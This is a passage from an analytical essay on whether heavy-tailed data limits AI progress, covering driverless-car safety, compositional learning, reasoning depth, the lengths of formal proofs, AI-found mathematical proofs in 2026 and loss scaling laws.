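Rare events are a more serious problem in driving because a car can't always look up the answer or decline to act. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), the engineer Philip Koopman argued that if dangerous surprises have a heavy tail, developers may never make driverless cars safe enough by test-driving them and fixing the failures they find.

Suppose a fleet meets one dangerous surprise every million miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the fleet will meet nearly all of them in 500 million miles. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, it will meet about 500 of them over the same distance, and fixing those 500 will remove only 0.5% of the danger.

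Driverless cars have nevertheless done well in comparisons with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

This shows that the cars are safer than people on those roads despite the tail. But they could be safer because they avoid common human errors, such as speeding and distraction, while still handling rare events badly. The cars have also driven too few miles to compare deaths, since about one person dies per 80 million miles of driving in the United States. The comparison also doesn't test driving and fixing alone, because Waymo uses simulation, limits where its cars operate, and lets them request advice from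 remote staff.

Koopman's argument could be tested directly by tracking how often new kinds of failure appear as vehicles drive more miles. The Good–Turing estimate also implies that if most recorded failures were of kinds seen only once, most future failures would probably be of kinds not yet seen.

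## New combinations of known parts

Many rare inputs, unlike birthdays, are new combinations of parts that a learner has met many times. A driver may never have seen a cyclist carrying a ladder through fog, but has seen cyclists, ladders and fog. A heavy tail of combinations need not slow learning if the learner can learn the parts and a rule for combining them.

### Billions of sets from 1,000 parts

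Suppose a shop sells 1,000 products, and each training example is a basket of four different products with its total price. There are (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997)/24 possible baskets, or about 41 billion. If they are all equally common, a learner that memorises whole baskets needs about 29 billion examples before it can price half of them. A learner that adds up the prices of single products only has to work out 1,000 prices, and about 2,500 baskets should be enough for that.

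The gap is even wider if some products are more popular than others. Suppose the products follow Zipf's law with a = 0 and customers pick each of the four products in a basket independently. The least popular product appears in about one basket in 1,900, but the four least popular products appear together in only about one in 130 trillion. Someone who looked only at how often whole baskets occur would conclude that nobody could learn to price them.

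This example is easy because the baskets come already divided into products and prices add up the same way for every basket. If the shop gave a different discount on every set of four products, the learner would have to see each set.

### Parts seen only once

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, analysed a learner of this kind when many of the parts are rare. In the language of the shop, their argument runs as follows:

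1. Bread and milk are in hundreds of baskets, so the learner can work out their prices from baskets that contain only common products.
2. Most of the remaining baskets contain just one rare product, such as saffron. Subtracting the known prices leaves the price of saffron, even if the shop has sold it only once.
3. The learner can then price a basket that contains both saffron and truffles, although nobody has ever bought the two together.

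If the totals contain no mistakes, the learner provably recovers the value of every common part and of nearly every rare part in the training data. If the totals contain random errors, the learner's estimate of each part seen only once includes the error from that example, so the squared error on a new combination grows in proportion to the number of such parts. The proof for this noisy case requires a thinner tail (a > 1).

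The theorem covers new combinations of known parts, but not new parts. The price of a product that never appeared in training is still unknown. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average error that falls as P^(-a/(1+a)), apart from logarithmic factors, which is the same exponent as for Hutter's memoriser. In their simulations, errors also rose when the tail was very heavy (a = 0), because more examples contained several rare parts, and two unknown prices can't be worked out from one total.

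They then tested neural networks on images. Each example contained three pictures of handwritten digits, and the network had to give their sum. Large digits were much rarer than small ones in the training data, where 0 appeared 77,435 times and 8 appeared 955 times. Every test example contained at least one 9, the rarest digit, and most of the combinations were absent from the training data. Networks that processed each picture separately before combining the results did well, but a network that mixed the three pictures from its first layer did much worse.

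In a harder version, Zhou and colleagues added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in many alphabets. Each character had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared exactly once in training. Each test example contained two of these characters, which no training example did. All the networks fitted the training examples almost perfectly, but the test loss was 0.14 to 0.18 for those that processed pictures separately and 23 for the one that mixed them. If the loss is the squared error, as in the theory, the sums were typically off by about 0.4 for the networks that processed pictures separately and 4.8 for the one that mixed them.

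Memorising the single examples helped. A penalty on large weights, which discourages memorisation, raised the training loss to only 0.02–0.05 but raised the test loss of the successful networks to 0.6–2.9.

Processing the pictures separately gave these networks the division into parts, an advantage that a learner doesn't usually have. The Omniglot test also reused the ten training pictures, so the networks did not have to recognise a new drawing of a character they had seen once.

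### Combining skills

Text does not come divided into parts, but Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that language models learn to combine skills anyway. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes a random set of skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. They also assume that a model's mistakes on questions about the texts rise and fall with its reducible loss. For pairs of skills, the argument is roughly this:

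1. Suppose a model fails on 5% of texts, each of which needs eight skills. If we join the texts in random pairs, the model fails on at most 10% of the joined texts.
2. A joined text needs 16 skills, which we can treat as eight random pairs.
3. Pairs of skills are now related to joined texts just as single skills are related to single texts. Any guarantee about single skills at a failure rate of 10% therefore also holds for pairs of skills at a failure rate of 5%.

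Each time the reducible loss halves, the model can combine twice as many skills with the same guaranteed level of success. Under the Chinchilla formula, halving the loss takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills. After three tenfold increases in both, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be good at most sets of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such sets, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

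*What do Language Models Learn and When?* says that, under the theory, combinations of skills emerge at the same rate as single skills. The formal result is weaker, because each doubling in the size of the combinations requires another halving of the loss.

The assumption that skills mix at random helps explain the result. Under this assumption, nearly every new text needs a combination of skills that is missing from the training data, so a model that failed on new combinations would have a high loss. Arora and Goyal assume that the loss falls and do not explain how models achieve this.

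Their guarantee is an average over combinations, weighted by frequency, so a model could satisfy it and still fail on most combinations of rare skills. They point out that combinations of more frequent skills should emerge sooner. When they asked chatbots to write a few lines illustrating several skills at once, the chatbots managed it, but did worse when some of the skills were harder or less common.

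### Connecting facts that never appear together

Sometimes the parts are facts, and a question requires combining two that appear in different places. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of the climate of France's capital. Articles about France name the capital and articles about Paris describe its climate, but an article about France seldom mentions the climate of Paris. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then use what it learned from articles about Paris.

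The test of this idea used small transformers trained from scratch on data from networks of 100 yes-or-no variables with about 100 direct links. Each training example showed a few neighbouring variables. Twenty-five pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked never appeared together.

A model can still estimate how such a pair is related, without any example that contains both variables, by using the variables in between. Suppose B lies between A and C. If B is true in 90% of the cases where A is true, and C is true in 80% of the cases where B is true but only 10% of those where it is false, then C is true in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73% of the cases where A is true.

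On the unseen pairs, models that wrote down values for other variables before answering came much closer to the right probabilities than models that answered directly. They chose these variables themselves and did about as well as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Their answers were very accurate after about 120 million tokens of training. Prystawski and colleagues also trained a model on examples that showed all the variables, including the test pairs. It needed more than three times as much training to answer directly with the same accuracy.

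The saving makes sense because 100 variables form 4,950 pairs but have only about 100 links. With ten times as many variables and links, there would be about 100 times as many pairs.

The steps helped only when the training examples grouped together variables that influenced one another. When the grouping was unrelated to influence, the models did not reliably learn the links between variables, so they had no accurate links to chain together.

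### Two-step recall without written steps

When the same models had to answer directly, they did badly on the unseen pairs. Their accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Models that failed tended to give the overall frequency of the target variable, as if the two variables were unrelated. Their direct answers were almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together, so the errors on unseen pairs did not come from a failure to learn the links.

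Language models can have the same weakness. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) cites tests in which researchers edited one fact in a language model. The model could repeat the new fact but failed to update answers that depended on it. For instance, a model edited to name a new president might still give the previous president's birthplace when asked where the president was born. People can have this difficulty too. In experiments that Rydel cites, people who had learned to associate A with B and B with C were often poor at connecting A with C.

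Counting pairs may therefore still be a reasonable guide to how much data a model needs to answer questions without writing down its steps. If it can write them down, it mainly needs to learn the links.

### Likely and unlikely answers

A learner that has fully mastered a rule should apply it equally well to common and rare cases. A shift cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 was much better at such tasks when the text or the task was a common one:

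| Task | What differed | Accuracy in the likely case | Accuracy in the unlikely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the version of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift cipher | Probability of the original message | 21% | 11% |

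Shifting each letter by 13 places is over 100 times as common on the internet as shifting by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". This wrong answer is fluent English, which suggests that GPT-4 was partly guessing a plausible sentence. People also guess this way when they read bad handwriting, which helps with ordinary sentences but not with strange ones.

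A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning…* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2024), repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. How common a task was barely affected the model's accuracy. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer task, and the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks returned on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

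The effect of the answer's probability was more persistent. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Reasoning raised accuracy for both groups but did not narrow the gap between them, which was 45 percentage points for o1 and 38 for GPT-4.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) retested the cipher on a wider range of models, including some trained to reason. Giving the models instructions based on a general strategy for the task helped most on uncommon shifts, and also helped weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini at its lowest effort setting. The experiment varied how common the shift was rather than how likely the answer was, so it has no bearing on the larger of o1's two gaps. All these models are far less capable than those of late 2026, in which both effects may be much smaller.

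McCoy and colleagues suggest that running code could remove the effect of probability. A short program decodes any message at any shift equally well, so a model that can write and run one does not have to apply the rule letter by letter itself.

### Training models to reason for longer

A long argument is a combination of steps, and the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with the number of steps. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the amount of training required grows with the number of steps. They generated logic puzzles about made-up properties. Each puzzle contains facts, rules such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows. A puzzle's depth is the number of successive steps in the proof.

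Using reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It saw each puzzle once, and the invented words meant that it could not rely on facts it already knew. The number of training steps it needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as D^γ, where D is the depth. The exponent γ depended on which logical words the rules could contain:

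| Logical words in the rules | γ | Training needed for twice the depth | Extra depth from twice the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "if" | 1.05 | 2.1 times as much | 94% |
| "if", "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 51% |
| "if", "and", "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times | 48% |
| "if", "and", "not", "or", "for all" | 2.60 | 6.1 times | 31% |

A power law fitted better than an exponential in every case. This is good evidence of composition, because the training required would have grown exponentially if the model had needed to learn every chain of steps separately. Returns still diminish, and they diminish faster when the logic is richer. Total computation may also grow faster than the number of training steps in the table, because each training step uses more computation if deeper puzzles need longer answers.

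The exponent also depended on the order of training. With rules that used only "if" and "and", raising the depth gradually gave an exponent of 1.33. Mixing all depths from the start gave 1.70, and training only on the deepest puzzles gave 2.36. Doubling the depth therefore took 2.5, 3.2 and 5.1 times as much training, respectively, on the same kind of puzzle.

Reinforcement learning did teach the model to build longer proofs than any it had trained on. With the richest logic, models trained on puzzles up to depth 12 or 14 could solve somewhat deeper ones, but their accuracy fell to about chance at three times the training depth. Training on deeper puzzles raised this limit roughly in proportion. Six frontier models that Wang and colleagues tested also did much worse on deep puzzles than on shallow ones.

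Some of the improvement carried over to other problems. Training on the richest logic raised the model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 49% to 60%, while training on the two simplest raised it only to about 52%. Each step in these puzzles is elementary, and the model could probably do most of them before this training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can lengthen chains of known steps than that it can teach new kinds of steps.

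### The spectrum of the training facts

In Rydel's own experiments, success depended on which facts a network was trained on as well as how many. Rydel used linear networks that assign each object a position and each relation a displacement. If relation x leads from one object to a second, and relation y leads from the second to a third, then relation z leads from the first to the third. The network is trained on some facts about each relation and has to learn that the displacement for z is the sum of the displacements for x and y.

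Each fact is an equation that the positions and arrows should satisfy. The eigenvalues of these equations measure how tightly the facts constrain each combination of positions and arrows. In a network with one layer, the error in a combination shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, much as in the kernel theories. If the eigenvalue is zero, the facts do not determine that combination, and further training on the same facts cannot determine it.

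Suppose we have a map of Paris and a map of London, but don't know where the cities are relative to each other. We can't work out how far Notre-Dame is from Big Ben, however long we study the maps. But if someone gives us the distance and direction from the Eiffel Tower to Tower Bridge, we can calculate the distance between any other pair of landmarks in the two cities.

Rydel's networks behaved the same way. After learning two separate structures, they could answer, on average, at most one of 80 questions about how objects in one related to objects in the other. Further training with one added fact linking the structures raised this to between 78 and 80. Without the link, the same amount of extra training made no difference. The new fact disrupted what most of the networks had already learned, but all except one of those affected recovered fully.

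The spectrum also affected how soon the networks learned compositions that the facts did determine. In a one-layer network, the slowest of 16 compositions took 5.4 times as long to learn as the fastest. The ratio fell to 2.0 with two layers and 1.2 with three, so depth seems to weaken the spectrum's effect. But the networks saw the most frequent facts only eight times as often as the least frequent, whereas word frequencies differ by factors of millions. The networks were also linear and combined relations by addition, so the results may not carry over to language models.

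### When composition breaks the link

A heavy tail of combinations does not have to slow learning if the learner can find the parts, the training data determine the rule that joins them, and the learner applies that rule reliably. To apply it reliably to long chains of parts, the learner usually has to write out the steps or use a program.

The parts must also be few enough, or common enough, to learn. Suppose the shop keeps adding products, and their popularity follows Zipf's law with a = 0.77, as for rare English words. If 1% of the items in the baskets are new to the learner, it fails on about 4% of baskets of four. Halving that failure rate to 2% takes about 5 times the data, the same as for a learner that only prices single products. Composition still takes far less data than memorising baskets, but the exponent now depends on the tail of the product distribution. With a fixed list of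 1,000 products, the error would eventually fall exponentially.

A learner that can check its own answers can also make up for missing knowledge by searching. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider tasks such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Trying every possible program would eventually succeed, so training helps by shortening the search. They prove that the greatest possible speed-up doubles with each bit of information the training data share with the solution. If specifying a solution takes 60 bits and the data supply 40 of them, the search can shrink from about 10^18 attempts to about a million.

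If the data obey Hilberg's hypothesis, the logarithm of this speed-up approaches its limit slowly. The remaining gap shrinks as n^-(1-β), where n is the number of training tokens, so with β = 0.8, halving it takes 32 times as much data. But because the gap is in the logarithm, halving a gap of 20 bits makes the search about 1,000 times as fast. The same power law can therefore give steeply diminishing returns in information but very large returns in speed, at least for the ideal solver in the proof. The maximum speed-up depends on how complex the source of the data is. Training on more data soon stops making the search faster if the source has only a few simple rules, but can continue to do so if the source keeps producing new material.

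## Proof lengths and the difficulty of mathematics

The heavy-tail argument implies that AI progress in mathematics should stall once systems have proved the theorems that have short proofs. Most proofs are short, so training data contains few long ones. Search can't easily make up for this, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

Formal proofs make this argument easier to check. They use a precise language such as Lean or Isabelle, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. Researchers can measure the length of these proofs, break them into parts, and tell for certain whether an AI system has found one.

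### Blind search

Suppose a prover has ten possible moves at each step and only one sequence of moves works. A 5-step proof is one of 100,000 sequences, and a 20-step proof is one of 10^20. At a billion attempts per second, trying every 5-step sequence would take a tenth of a millisecond, while trying every 20-step sequence would take about 3,200 years.

Working forwards from known truths is even worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) shows this with a deliberately silly example. Joining every pair of ten true statements with "and" gives about 100 new ones, and joining every pair of those gives about 10,000. After four rounds there are about 10^16 true statements, nearly all of them worthless.

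Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that the difficulty of mathematics is inherent. No algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, and they conclude that open questions will remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people.

Early neural provers behaved much as the argument predicts. The prover in *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (2019) found proofs for 35% of the theorems that people had proved in ten commands or fewer, but for only about 3% of those with longer proofs. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) reports a similar drop for lemmas from Olympiad problems. OpenAI's o3-mini proved 5.8% of the lemmas with proofs of 11 to 15 lines and 1.9% of those with 26 to 100 lines. Two models built for writing Lean proofs proved nothing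 that needed more than ten lines.

### How long proofs are

The clearest sign of a power law comes from the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library for Isabelle. Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues analysed its contents as of April 2015 in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*. Half of the 215 articles had at most 2,000 lines, while the nine largest held at least 23% of all the lines. The distribution of article sizes looked close to a straight line on log-log axes, but a judgement by eye is weak evidence for a power law. Each article is also a collection of definitions and proofs, so its size is not the length of a single proof.

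The depth of a single proof can be measured by its levels of nesting, meaning proofs inside proofs. Of the 64,497 proofs, 76% had a single level and 1.4% had five or more. Up to the tenth level, the number of proofs fell by an average factor of 2.6 with each further level. This decline is nearly exponential, so nesting depth has no heavy tail.

*InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports data on proof length. Its prover attempted about 82,000 problems in Lean and proved or disproved 17% of them. The lengths of the shortest proofs of the solved problems followed a close to log-linear distribution. A straight line on a plot with only one logarithmic axis normally means exponential decay, which is much faster than a power law.

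This distribution of proof lengths depends on the prover as well as the problems. A simple search strategy found proofs that averaged 1.66 lines, while a strategy guided by a second model, trained to judge which partial proofs were promising, found proofs that averaged 4.44 lines. Wu and colleagues expect the unsolved 83% of problems to have longer proofs, so the true tail may be much heavier than the measured one.

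Three studies cover Mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people have written. The table compares their results with the others.

| Collection | What researchers counted | Shape of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of Formal Proofs | Lines per article | Roughly a power law, judged by eye |
| Archive of Formal Proofs | Levels of nesting per proof | Nearly exponential |
| Problems solved by InternLM2.5-StepProver | Lines in the shortest proof found | Nearly log-linear, so probably exponential |
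| Mathlib | Length of each item as written | Long-tailed |
| Mathlib | How many other items use each item | Heavy-tailed |

The last row comes from *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which traced 8.4 million references among 308,129 items and fitted heavy-tailed curves to the counts. A basic fact about equality had 69,580 uses, while most results had few. "Heavy-tailed" is a broader description than "power law", since a lognormal also qualifies. The paper cites an earlier study of links in three online mathematics encyclopedias that found no clear power law. The Mathlib counts measure how often proofs reuse a result, not how long the proofs are. The number of results that a single proof uses falls within a narrow range.

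So the evidence supports calling proof lengths long-tailed, but not calculating a learning curve from a tail exponent, as one can for words. A proof's length also depends on who writes it. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, found a median of 10 to 17 tokens in three libraries written by people and 22 to 49 in four written by AI systems. (A token here is a word or symbol of code.)

It is also hard to tell in advance which theorems are in the tail. Blanchette and colleagues tried to predict the size of a proof from the size of its statement, and the fit varied greatly between articles. For about half of the articles, statement size explained less than 50% of the variation in proof size, or there were too few data to fit.

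### Written length and expanded length

A proof can be short because it refers to earlier results, which refer to still earlier ones. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, therefore measured both the written length and the expanded length of each item in Mathlib. The written length is the number of tokens the item's author typed. The expanded length is the number of symbols left after repeatedly replacing every reference with what it refers to, until only Lean's basic terms remain. They also measured each item's depth, the number of layers of references below it.

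An item's expanded length roughly doubles with each layer below it, while its written length hardly changes. The median written length is about 50 to 120 tokens, whether items have a few layers below them or close to 300. The statement that zero is infinitesimal takes 8 tokens and expands to 3.6 × 10^31 symbols. The longest expansion, that of a theorem in algebraic geometry, has about 10^104 symbols.

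Very little writing can produce such numbers. Suppose we write 300 definitions, each using the previous one twice. The last definition is one line long but expands to 2^299, or about 10^90, copies of the first. A prover that already has the 299th definition needs only one more line, so the expanded length is almost useless for judging how hard the next step is.

Aksenov and colleagues compare this with writing numbers in decimal. Because we have names for ten, a hundred and a thousand, we can write a million in a few symbols instead of a million tally strokes. Names help less with arbitrary strings of letters. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the list of names grows only polynomially with the length of the strings it covers, it can't shorten all strings by more than a constant factor, because most strings have no repeated pattern to name. They conclude that the mathematics people do is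 a small and unusually compressible part of all formally true mathematics.

The doubling is weak evidence for this, because it happens in almost any library whose items refer to at least two items in the layer below. The constant written length is more informative, but contributors to Mathlib deliberately split long proofs into lemmas. Some of the expansion is bookkeeping. Li and colleagues found that Lean automatically inserts 74% of the references, for example to record that a whole number also counts as a real number. In their version of the reference graph, Mathlib is only 84 layers deep.

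Even so, the measurements undermine the simple form of the argument. An advanced theorem can depend on an astronomically long chain of reasoning and still need only a short proof from results mathematicians have already proved.

### How lemmas make search cheaper

Suppose the 20-step proof from before passes through three known statements, after steps 5, 10 and 15. The prover can now search for four proofs of 5 steps each, which takes at most 4 × 100,000 = 400,000 attempts instead of 10^20.

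Finding the three statements is the hard part. If the prover had to choose each one from a list of candidates and test every combination separately, it would save no work once each list had more than about 63,000 entries. With a million candidates for each, it would need up to 4 × 10^23 attempts, more than blind search. The prover therefore needs a better way to find lemmas than enumeration, such as drawing on experience with similar problems.

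Experience also helps with single steps. If a trained model picks the right move half the time, it needs about a million attempts on average to get all 20 steps right. If it picks the right move 80% of the time, it needs about 87. The average number of attempts still grows exponentially with proof length, but at 80% each added step increases it by only a quarter, while in blind search each added step multiplies it by ten.

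The lemmas in the example don't shorten the proof, which still has 20 steps. A lemma shortens a proof only if the proof uses it more than once, but the reduction can then be enormous. In the 1930s, the logician Gerhard Gentzen showed that in standard systems of logic, every lemma can be removed from a proof by writing out the lemma's own proof wherever it is used. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts later results on how much longer this can make a proof. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov proved that in the worst case, the length of the proof without lemmas grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. A tower of three twos, 2^(2^(2^n)), already reaches about 10^77 at n = 3. George Boolos then gave an example of a theorem whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but could not fit in the physical universe without them.

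Aryal looked for this effect in Mathlib by calculating how long each proof would be without its intermediate claims. Some proofs would grow by a factor of 2^300 to 2^450. These are exceptions, because proofs use 74% of the intermediate claims only once. Claims used only once don't shorten a proof, but they can make it easier to find or read.

Some mathematical statements have no helpful lemmas, as far as anyone knows. One example is the statement that no assignment of values satisfies a particular random logical formula with 300 yes-or-no variables. Aksenov and colleagues point out that, on standard assumptions in complexity theory, proving this typically takes exponentially many steps, because no set of definitions avoids checking the cases. The pessimistic argument would be right if provers had to deal with typical formal statements, but mathematicians rarely ask about these, perhaps because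 they could not have made progress on them.

### What provers gain from more search

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, built the search for lemmas into ByteDance's prover. It works as follows:

1. One model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. A second model turns this into a Lean outline made up of lemmas that still lack proofs. Its training rewards outlines with at least three lemmas, all plausible.
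3. A third model tries to prove or disprove each lemma.
4. If it can't do either, the system splits that lemma into smaller ones in the same way. If a lemma turns out to be false, the second model revises the outline.

The system solved 580 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition. The number solved rose log-linearly with the computation used for search, so each doubling added about the same number of problems. Most solutions came in the first few hours, but harder ones kept arriving until the 53rd hour. This is a clear case of diminishing returns to search. We would expect this pattern if the computation needed to find a proof grew exponentially with its difficulty and the problems were spread evenly over a range of difficulties.

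Improving the prover mattered more than searching for longer:

| System | Computation per problem | Share of PutnamBench solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (Google DeepMind) | 500 days on a TPU chip | 56% |
| Seed-Prover 1.0 | 18 days on an H20 chip | 50% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 days on an H20 chip | 88% |

The two kinds of chip are not directly comparable, but both versions of Seed-Prover used the same kind. The newer version solved far more problems with little more than half the computation. We therefore can't use a log-linear curve for one system to predict how much the next system will achieve with the same amount of computation.

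Provers can also make up for the shortage of long proofs by producing their own. Wu and colleagues added each proof that their system found to its training data, then searched again with a larger search budget. Seed-Prover 1.5 trained mainly on problems that it could solve only some of the time, and its success rate on them rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The proof assistant checks each attempt, so nobody has to write more examples. But a system learns this way only from problems it can already sometimes solve. In Wu and colleagues' project, 98.5% of the computing time went to problems that stayed unsolved.

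Proof length still mattered in 2026, when Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models on logic problems whose proofs fit on a few pages (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*). Success fell strongly as problems became larger and proofs longer. Length may not be the whole cause, since larger problems also have more facts to keep track of. Some strong models' correct proofs were also longer than their average proof. The models often wrote steps that they rejected as wrong when shown them in isolation. This suggests that some of the failures on long proofs come from poor checking, and a proof assistant can do the checking for them.

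### The proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems with no existing proof to learn from. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The proof shows that under a smooth outside force, the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it.

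In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the same thing can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao described it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that the models found the proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

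These results refute the strong claim that progress must stall once the theorems with easy proofs run out. They also can't have come from blind search. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would each need to try about 30 billion sequences per second to cover all 10^20 in the 20-step example, and a research proof has far more than 20 steps.

Dean and Naibo listed Navier–Stokes among the open questions they had in mind. They argued that AI's successes came from brute force and concerned only logically simple statements, which a single finite example could confirm. Neither part of that description fits the new proofs. Their theorem about algorithms still holds, but it only rules out a method that settles every statement. It doesn't establish how many of the problems that interest mathematicians a computer can solve.

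We can learn much less about returns from the proofs. The Navier–Stokes proof took up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for a single agent. We can't tell from this one figure whether a problem twice as hard would take twice as much computation or a million times as much.

Selection is another difficulty. A laboratory that solves five of six famous problems would publish the same five proofs as one that solves five of a thousand, but the second would face a very heavy tail of unsolved problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 is a mild example. It solved 15 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but its developers observed that these were relatively simple or that it had proved a simplified version.

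Famous problems are also unusual because mathematicians have worked on them for decades. They are harder than average, since the easy approaches have already failed, but they also come with partial results that a prover can use as lemmas. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started from a good outline, their success is mainly evidence that AI can carry out a very long proof. If they didn't, it is also evidence that AI can find the intermediate statements, which is the harder part of the search.

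AI systems organise their proofs less economically than people do. Aryal compiled 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Proving each repeated piece once and reusing it would shorten many of the proofs. On average, OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, compared with 73% for Mathlib's. Leaving out proofs that call automated tools narrowed the gap to 55% against 86%. Asher and Pellegrino found that AI-written libraries more often prove facts inside a single proof, where no other proof can use them. The same is true of Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs, so the pattern may come partly from trying to prove a particular theorem. If later provers depend on these libraries, the lack of reusable lemmas could slow them down, though nobody has measured this.

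The best evidence on selection comes from a small test called First Proof, which Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman describe. Mathematicians set ten results from their own research as problems and withheld the proofs. AI systems solved most of the problems without human help within a week of their release. Because the mathematicians chose the problems in advance, the test counts failures as well as successes. But each problem was an intermediate step in its author's work, and the author already knew that it had a proof of manageable length. An open conjecture may be false or have only proofs too long for anyone to find.

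## From falling loss to longer tasks

Loss measures how well a model predicts single tokens, but people mostly want AI systems to finish jobs, which can take hundreds of decisions. Step 3 of the argument assumes that if loss improves slowly, so does the ability to finish jobs.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics test for strong high-school students, rose in a nearly straight line with compute. In the Forethought essay, Ord points out that the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take such a pattern as a sign of brute force. Ord adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that in any other field people would expect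 a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

Ord also restates OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws in terms of accuracy, defined as 1 divided by the loss. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so a 10% improvement takes 1.1^20, or nearly 7, times the compute. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but he thinks they reduce it at every level of accuracy without changing how steeply it rises.

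If we use the reducible loss instead, Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/6 gives the 6th power, which is still steep. More important for step 3, Ord himself allows that the practical value of AI systems may grow much faster than technical measures of their quality.

### Meek models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use diminishing returns to predict that cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. In their model, two developers each start with a training budget of $1,000. The "meek" developer's budget never changes, while the leader's grows 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year) and better algorithms (a further factor of 2.8). The loss of each is

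loss = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

where C is the effective number of arithmetic operations in training, about 10^20 for the first $1,000. The formula gives these results:

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek model's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
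| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader spends far more. To connect loss with ability, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The gap in predicted scores also grows and then closes.

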